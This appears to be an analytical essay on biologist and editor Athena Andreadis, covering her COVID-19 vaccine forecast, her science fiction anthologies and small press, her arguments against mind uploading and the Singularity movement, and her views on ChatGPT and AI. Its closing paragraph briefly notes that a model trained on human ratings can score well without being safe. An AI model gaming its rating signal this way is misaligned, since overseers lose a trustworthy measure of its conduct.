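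Later human trials used much smaller doses. In one, PEARL, healthy older adults took 5 or 10 milligrams once a week for 48 weeks. Side effects were about as common as with placebo, but the drug didn't significantly reduce visceral fat, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. These results are modest, and a 48-week trial can't show whether rapamycin lengthens human life. Andreadis had told readers to ask what human tests of any miracle cure showed, and tests of rapamycin haven't shown much yet.

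Her caution worked less well in the pandemic. In an essay on Astrogator's Logs on 20 May 2020, she wrote of a COVID-19 vaccine, "It is possible we may never get one". Her reason was that the virus stores its genes as RNA, and many RNA viruses, such as HIV, mutate too fast for a vaccine to keep up. She thought even a "wildly optimistic" schedule would take more than a year.

British regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than seven months after her post and less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised two that month.

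The same essay contains good reasons for a more hopeful forecast. She noted that this virus seemed to mutate slowly, that earlier work on the related SARS and MERS viruses gave researchers a head start, and that at least 90 vaccine projects were under way. She named the Oxford and Moderna candidates as the leaders, and both succeeded. HIV was also a poor comparison, because almost nobody clears an HIV infection unaided, whereas most people recover from COVID-19, a sign that the immune system could learn to fight the virus.

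She had only said that failure was possible, so the vaccines didn't strictly prove her wrong, but her timetable was wrong. She was right that a vaccine would need regular renewal, and manufacturers have updated theirs repeatedly as the virus changed.

She argued that the world needed a vaccine because reaching herd immunity through infection could, by her estimate, kill up to 80 million people. She assumed that 70% of the world would have to catch the virus and that 1.3% of those infected would die. For a population of 7.8 billion, those figures give about 71 million deaths. The 1.3% came from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, whose passengers were much older than the world's population, so the rate was probably too high. Even half as many deaths would have justified her conclusion that waiting for infection to run its course was "appallingly brutal".

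### Two anthologies

Andreadis was dissatisfied with most science fiction. In her introduction to *The Other Half of the Sky*, she complained that fans equate space opera with galactic empires, gadgets and messianic heroes who are "invariably white men", and called this a "systemic failure of imagination". Liptak (2015) quotes the introduction with approval in *Book Review*.

The anthology, which she edited with Kay Holt, was published in April 2013. Its sixteen stories all have female protagonists. Astrogator's Logs' *The Other Half of the Sky* describes them as heroes "who happen to be women", working as captains, engineers, artists or pirates in universes where they are fully human. The contributors included Ken Liu, Martha Wells and Joan Slonczewski, according to Black Gate's *The Groundbreaking SF Anthologies of Athena Andreadis*.

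The book did very well for a small-press anthology. Aliette de Bodard's "The Waiting Stars" won the Nebula Award for best novelette (FeminineFantastique, *The Other Half of the Sky*, 2014). Gardner Dozois, who edited the best-known annual selection of science fiction, reprinted that story and two others, according to Boing Boing's *The Other Half of the Sky* (2014).

*To Shape the Dark* followed in May 2016, with fifteen stories about women scientists. Andreadis thought the genre mostly treated science as either triumph or hubris, and Astrogator's Logs describes the collection as "science not-as-usual". In one story, botanists find human bones inside a giant pitcher plant. In another, two wives in their eighties set their plants on a corporate spy. Publishers Weekly called the collection "extraordinary", and Dozois reprinted two of its stories.

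### Candlemark & Gleam

Both anthologies came from Candlemark & Gleam, a New England press that Kate Sullivan ran alone while working full-time. When Andreadis was looking for a publisher for the first, only Sullivan offered her fair terms. Three years later Andreadis proposed the second, and Sullivan replied that she would love to publish it but was planning to close the press because the work was draining her. Andreadis answered, "Don't close it—give it to me!" She bought the press on 16 November 2015.

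Andreadis told Dillon that Sullivan had founded the press in 2011, but the evidence for 2010 is better. Locus' *Candlemark & Gleam Sold* (2025) gives 2010 as the founding year. Hutchins says in *Interview with Kate Sullivan, of Candlemark & Gleam* that the press had published books since 2010, and Publishers Weekly put its founding five years before the 2015 sale.

Publishers Weekly counted 28 titles at the time of the sale, across many kinds of speculative fiction. Andreadis kept the range but wanted science fiction to dominate. She told Lundoff (2015), in *Athena Andreadis Interview*, that she looked above all for original concepts and good craft. She wanted wonder without triumphalism, respect for scientific principles, and societies diverse "beyond lip service". She said she had a weakness for "evolved space opera", and thought that publishers chasing "edgy" work had neglected some major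 talents.

To find those writers, she switched the press to invitations and referrals. About ten authors had already agreed to show her their work. Others could still send a query with a one-page synopsis and up to ten pages of the book. In *Editor Interview*, Andreadis (2016) said she could often reject a piece within a few paragraphs, but read nearly every sample to the end. She also said she didn't care who a writer was or what they had published. She may well have judged the manuscripts she received that way, but invitations favour writers whom the editor or her friends already know.

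The press later opened more widely, then closed again on 23 March 2023 to new authors unless a trusted colleague recommended them. In the notice, reproduced in Authors Publish's *Candlemark & Gleam* (2023), the press blamed a full queue and "the problems created by ChatGPT", and admitted that the change was terrible for new writers.

Andreadis told Lundoff that running a small press was much like running a laboratory on soft money, as she had done for two decades. A press also risks losing its successful authors to publishers who can pay them more.

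Melissa Scott, who had written stories for both anthologies, stayed with the press. Andreadis encouraged her to develop the stories into *Finders*, the first novel of a planned trilogy and, according to Andreadis, Scott's first original science fiction in two decades. By March 2024, the press had published two space operas and two fantasies by Scott.

Locus reported that the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* had reviewed 70% of Candlemark's books and given five of them starred reviews. The figure probably comes from the press itself and seems to include Sullivan's years as well. The other reviews weren't necessarily favorable. Still, many small presses struggle to get any attention from the magazine, and Candlemark published only a few books a year.

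Andreadis sold the press to Scott in March 2025. She wrote on Bluesky that she couldn't have left it in hands "more loving and capable". Scott planned to publish books by Martha Hood, Jo Graham and Justin Robinson that year and to open the press to submissions again for 2026.

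## What has she argued about mind uploading, the Singularity and AI?

Andreadis (2009) argued against mind uploading in *Ghost in the Shell*, written for H+ Magazine, whose readers mostly liked the idea. She was reacting to a report on memory chips in which a researcher described brain cells as "nothing but leaky bags of salt solution" and saw no need for a grand theory of the mind to fix a signal-processing problem. Andreadis concluded that many transhumanists are uncomfortable with biology and would rather bypass it.

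She asked how people could live forever and still be recognizably themselves. She thought it might eventually be feasible to keep the brain working indefinitely, but that moving it into a new container was "intrinsically impossible".

The article mixes an argument about identity, that a copy of a person would not be that person, with one about engineering, that nobody could make a working copy. Even if the first is right, it doesn't prove the second. People can copy a painting, for example, even though the copy isn't the original.

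### A descendant, not a survivor

Andreadis started from the premise that a mind is "an emergent property" of its particular brain, "nothing more, but also nothing less", and dies when that brain dies.

Andreadis called a computer copy of a person's brain "a clone-like descendant" because the copy would be a different person. Suppose a machine scans Maria's brain without harming it, and a computer runs the copy. The copy has Maria's memories and believes it is Maria, but Maria is still lying in the scanner, and the two start having different experiences as soon as the copy wakes up. If Maria dies a week later, the copy's survival doesn't help her. If the scan itself kills her, the only difference is that she dies a week earlier.

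This is a good argument, and it needs almost no neuroscience. The debate was also old. A critic in The New Atlantis recalled presenting a paper against uploading at a 2003 transhumanist conference. Some transhumanists agree with her on this. Stolyarov (2013), in *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same*, called uploading a mind and then killing the body "bizarrely counterproductive" for anyone who wants to go on existing, and knew of no serious transhumanist who endorsed it.

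Others do endorse something close to it. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argued that preserving the brain and uploading the mind later is "a cure for death". Scientific American reports that the philosopher David Chalmers compared the process to sleep. He argued that each waking is a bit like the start of a new person, and that since this is good enough for ordinary survival, reconstruction after death would be too.

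Andreadis's argument has a weak point, because she required "continuity of consciousness", which dreamless sleep and anaesthesia both interrupt. She could answer that the same living brain lasts through the night. That is a sensible criterion, but it assumes that a person survives only if the brain does, which defenders of uploading deny. Maria's case is a problem for Chalmers's view, though, because it is hard to see how she could have become her copy while she is alive beside it.

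Replying to readers of *Another Double Hit!*, her blog post about the article, Andreadis wrote that she thought a simulated copy would be conscious if it were complex enough. She considered such a copy a full person, so mining it for data to help the original would raise the moral problems of slavery.

This concedes a lot, because if a simulation can be conscious, a mind like Maria's could exist without Maria's brain, even if Maria herself could not. A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) argued that if the brain works by computation, an exact replica would think and feel as the original does, whether its parts were cells, "Tinkertoys, or zeros and ones". Andreadis came close to agreeing, but denied that the replica would be the same person. The concession also weakens her complaint that people wrongly compare brains to computers. A defender of uploading quoted by Econlib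 (2012) says this is more than a comparison, because minds literally process signals and quite different devices can do the same processing.

### Could anyone build the copy?

Andreadis pointed out that a baby's brain is already wired and working at birth. It forms as the embryo develops, so nobody can insert it afterwards "like an engine in a car chassis". She is right about how brains develop, but that doesn't rule out copying a finished one.

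Scanning is a more serious obstacle. She said that a scan would have to leave the brain unharmed and record enough detail to recreate it. Making a copy requires only the detail, but leaving the brain unharmed matters to the person being scanned. Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) describes a scan that recorded synapses but destroyed the tissue. The scan also lost the proteins and ion concentrations needed to reconstruct the activity of a single synapse.

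Biologists mapped the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn says that simulations of the worm still fail and suspects that the idea of uploading rests on bad metaphysics. A simpler explanation for the failures is missing data, since a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is.

Scanning has improved a great deal. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, which supplied some of the information missing from older maps. But the harmless, complete scan that Andreadis described was still far off, because the researchers had to kill the mouse and slice up the tissue, and a human brain has more than a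 million times the volume of that sample.

### What a brain needs from a body

Andreadis also argued that much of the brain interprets signals from the body and its surroundings. Without these signals, she wrote, a brain in a computer could end up "losing its mind". She gave phantom limb pain as an example of what happens when the body's corrections are missing. She had made a similar case on her blog, Astrogator's Logs, in May 2009, a week before its post on artificial wombs, *Equalizer or Terminator?* (2009). On the blog, she called the body the mind's "major shaper and inseparable partner", and said that people learn through it, whether using a screwdriver or judging a social situation.

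Her examples support a weaker claim. People with phantom pain feel a limb that is gone, but they don't go mad. She mentions the actor Christopher Reeve to show how hard nerve damage is to repair, but he directed films after an injury paralysed him from the neck down. He still had his sight, hearing and hormones, so his case doesn't show that a brain could manage with no body. Andreadis relied on a science fiction story by Paolo Bacigalupi for her warning that an uploaded mind might lose its empathy.

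The natural reply is to simulate the body too. Andreadis expected this and answered that recreating the entire universe would put us "in god territory" and that someone could still unplug the computer. But the copy would need only believable signals, not a universe, and the risk of unplugging doesn't make uploading impossible. The signals would still be hard to produce. In the post on wombs, she wrote that the hormones involved in pregnancy alone would tax a medium-sized factory.

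In the H+ version, Andreadis also warned that thinking at light speed would probably cause madness, because events would seem to happen all at once. She left this argument out of the reprint, *Ghost in the Shell* (Astrogator's Logs, 2009). The argument was poor, since an operator could run the simulation at the speed of a living brain.

### Replacing the brain slowly

Andreadis rejected the common argument that brain replacement is harmless because the body replaces its cells all the time. Neurons are an exception, she argued, because we are born with nearly all we will ever have. In H+ she allowed for a few new neurons in the olfactory system, which handles smell. The reprint adds "and possibly in the hippocampus", a region important for memory.

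The hippocampus now looks like the better candidate for producing new neurons in adults. A 2012 study that dated cells by carbon-14 found almost no new neurons in the adult human olfactory bulb, although rodents make many there. Her slip is odd because she avoided mouse models on the grounds that people differ from mice. In July 2025, researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute reported finding dividing precursor cells in the adult human hippocampus, with large differences between people. How much the resulting neurons matter is still disputed, but she was right that most neurons last a lifetime.

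Neurons can last a lifetime, but they replace most of their proteins, many within weeks, so people already survive a slow change of brain material. Defenders of uploading extend this to whole cells. Lanier, a critic, retells their thought experiment in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*. Silicon devices replace a person's neurons one by one, and software then replaces the devices. If the person, say Maria, is still Maria after the first swap and after the second, defenders ask when she would disappear.

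Andreadis's own plan for a longer life depends on replacement, so her objection must be to silicon, not to replacement itself. In the May 2009 post she was "fairly certain that we have to stick with carbon" to get seamless form and function. That is a prediction about engineering, and she also listed cochlear implants among the artificial parts that already work. A silicon neuron would be much harder to make, because it would have to grow and drop connections and respond to the brain's chemistry, but gradual replacement still leaves an artificial brain possible in principle. Moving that brain into software would be a further step and would raise the problem of the copy again.

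Her own plan used embryonic stem cells. Doctors would have to put new nerve cells in the right place, keep them alive, make them mature and get them to form synapses. In 2009 each step was barely possible in a dish. Doctors would also have to work slowly, so that the new cells could join existing networks without erasing the person. If they could safely renew 1% of the brain a year, renewing all of it once would take a century, and she feared that replacement might never catch up with ageing.

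She noted that such work had begun with Parkinson's disease, where the damage is in a small, well-defined area. In April 2025, researchers reported from two small trials that nerve cells grown from stem cells had survived in patients' brains and produced dopamine, the chemical the disease depletes. This supports her choice of method, but replacing one type of cell falls far short of renewing the parts of the brain that store a lifetime of memories.

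Some H+ readers were annoyed. One, quoted in Weird Things' *transhumanists at h+ vs. a skeptical biologist*, compared the discussion to cavemen wondering whether stone weapons could solve "the cave-bear problem" and argued that nobody knows what people will be able to do in 10,000 years. That is a fair reply to her doubts about scanning, but better technology doesn't turn a copy into the original. The Weird Things post sided with her and argued that trusting future people to solve every difficulty was much like prayer.

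### The Summit and its speakers

Three months before the H+ article, Andreadis had attacked the people who promoted these ideas. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied advanced technologies, was organising its fourth annual Singularity Summit. Andreadis wrote in *Girl Cooties Menace the Singularity!*, a post on Astrogator's Logs, that all the summit's speakers were white men and that some had no relevant qualification except their belief that the Singularity was near.

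Andreadis says a representative of the institute told her they had searched hard for qualified women and found none, and asked whether she would rather they "picked a token female with nothing to say." By her account, one of the speakers added that the gender war belonged to the eighties. Only her side of this exchange is known, but Treder (2009), in *Women, Men, Logic, and Emotion*, confirms that the first list had no women and that one of the final 25 speakers was a woman. Andreadis noted that this woman was an employee of the institute.

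She was just as scathing about the science, writing that a genuine biologist at the Summit would be like an astrophysicist at an astrologers' convention. She counted two speakers who "sorta kinda qualify as biologists". One had originated a theory of quantum effects in microtubules, the structures that tau binds to, and she called the theory the molecular equivalent of Intelligent Design. The other had presented a link between faulty mitochondria and cell damage as news, though it had been in textbooks since the seventies.

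There was at least one, Ed Boyden, an MIT professor of biological engineering and brain sciences. A press release from the Singularity Institute (2009), dated four days before her post, lists him. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, described Boyden's talk on controlling the brain with light as dense and the work as "pretty mind-blowing". The audience wasn't uniformly credulous either. Most of the people in the room disagreed when a speaker suggested that machines with general intelligence might be about ten years away.

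Boyden's presence at the Summit doesn't show that its main claims were sound. Overcoming Bias' *Singularity PR Dupes?* asks whether the organisers were borrowing credibility from distinguished speakers who never addressed those claims. This criticism is better than hers because it doesn't depend on the speakers being ignorant.

She returned to the subject in *I Coulda Been a Messiah!* on Astrogator's Logs. A friend who had just become a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Andreadis had also been a fellow, told her that transhumanism was a white boys' club because "primarily white boys think about this stuff". Andreadis replied that she had been thinking about longevity, genetic engineering and brain function ever since she became a biologist. She joked that her mistake was failing to call her thoughts a movement and register it as a nonprofit. She put transhumanists'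 collective scientific knowledge at the level of a first-year college student, "if that", and complained that money for bogus science came at the expense of real research.

A commenter objected that forecasters' skin colour and sex have very little to do with whether their predictions are correct. Andreadis agreed, but replied that they do affect "the questions posed and the assumptions that often dictate the answers". That is reasonable, since a group that sees the body as an obstacle will ask how to leave it, while a neurobiologist may ask how to keep a brain healthy. But her point only explains why people study uploading, and can't show that uploading would fail. Neither can her remark in H+ that transhumanists think blood, sweat and tears are "proper only for women and weaklings", for which she gave no evidence.

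Stolyarov pointed out that a transhumanist needn't favour uploading, so the case against uploading doesn't refute transhumanism as a whole. Andreadis herself wanted better bodies and wrote that she wouldn't mind having wings.

### ChatGPT and Midjourney

Andreadis wrote about AI at length on Astrogator's Logs in January 2023, when it was already being used in her own fields. She thought the text ChatGPT produced and the pictures Midjourney produced looked human only on the surface, because both programs lacked context and couldn't integrate concepts. Her example was a long ChatGPT essay that praised churros, the fried pastries, as precision surgical tools.

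She was more worried about how the programs would affect people. Their makers had trained them on artists' work without consent or payment. Users could only rent the tools, and the owners could raise the price at will. She expected writing and illustration to survive but pay even less, until they became hobbies for people with time and money. She also thought easy results would feed an American distrust of expertise, and compared this to ordinary people who started managing their own investments and made huge errors. She asked why companies were automating art when people still lacked robots that could clean a house or make a decent sandwich.

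Some of her claims need qualifying. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and run themselves, had come out five months earlier, so renting was not the only option. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, although the judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use. She gave no figures for artists' incomes, though her own press soon had trouble with ChatGPT.

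Her assessment of what the programs could do was fair for early 2023 but is now out of date. In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics, which is hard to do without integrating concepts.

The problem of models stating wrong guesses as fact has lasted longer, and leading models still sometimes do it. Andreadis had noted that people do this too, citing physicists who told her that DNA built with arsenic was an amazing new fact of biology.

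The essay seems to be her last substantial statement on AI. Her Bluesky posts that survive in a third-party copy, from January 2024 to March 2025, don't mention it.

### An intelligence without "niceness"

Andreadis never ruled out artificial intelligence, which she called "far likelier than uploading" in the 2009 comments. She reserved judgement on whether it would be superior to people, asking what "superior" would mean, and expected its makers to need time to fine-tune it. In a later comment under the reprint of her uploading article, apparently from 2012, she wrote that an AI would be completely different from us and would not have "niceness" built in, "because it cannot be quantified".

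Her case against uploading is therefore no reason to worry less about AI. Uploading has to preserve a particular person, which building an AI doesn't require. A computer that is nothing like a brain may still become very capable, and its makers can't count on it to share human motives. She drew on her scientific knowledge to dismiss the Singularity, but her biological arguments don't show that machine intelligence is limited.

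The Summit's organisers took the danger seriously. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* reports that Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, saw two possible futures, one in which robots kill everyone and one in which people live forever. Andreadis made fun of the idea of living forever but had little to say about robots killing everyone. When a reader brought up a dispute between an AI researcher and the institute, she compared it to arguing over the fine points of Ptolemy's astronomy.

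Her reason for expecting no niceness is open to question, because developers now train models on people's ratings of their answers, which turns a kind of niceness into a number. But this training rewards whatever the raters like, and a model can score well without being safe. Her argument about bodies is more troubling. She wrote that without empathy humans are "at best idiot savants, at worst psychotic killers", and that a mind might lose its empathy if it lost its body. If she was right, an AI that never had a body would be a reason to worry.
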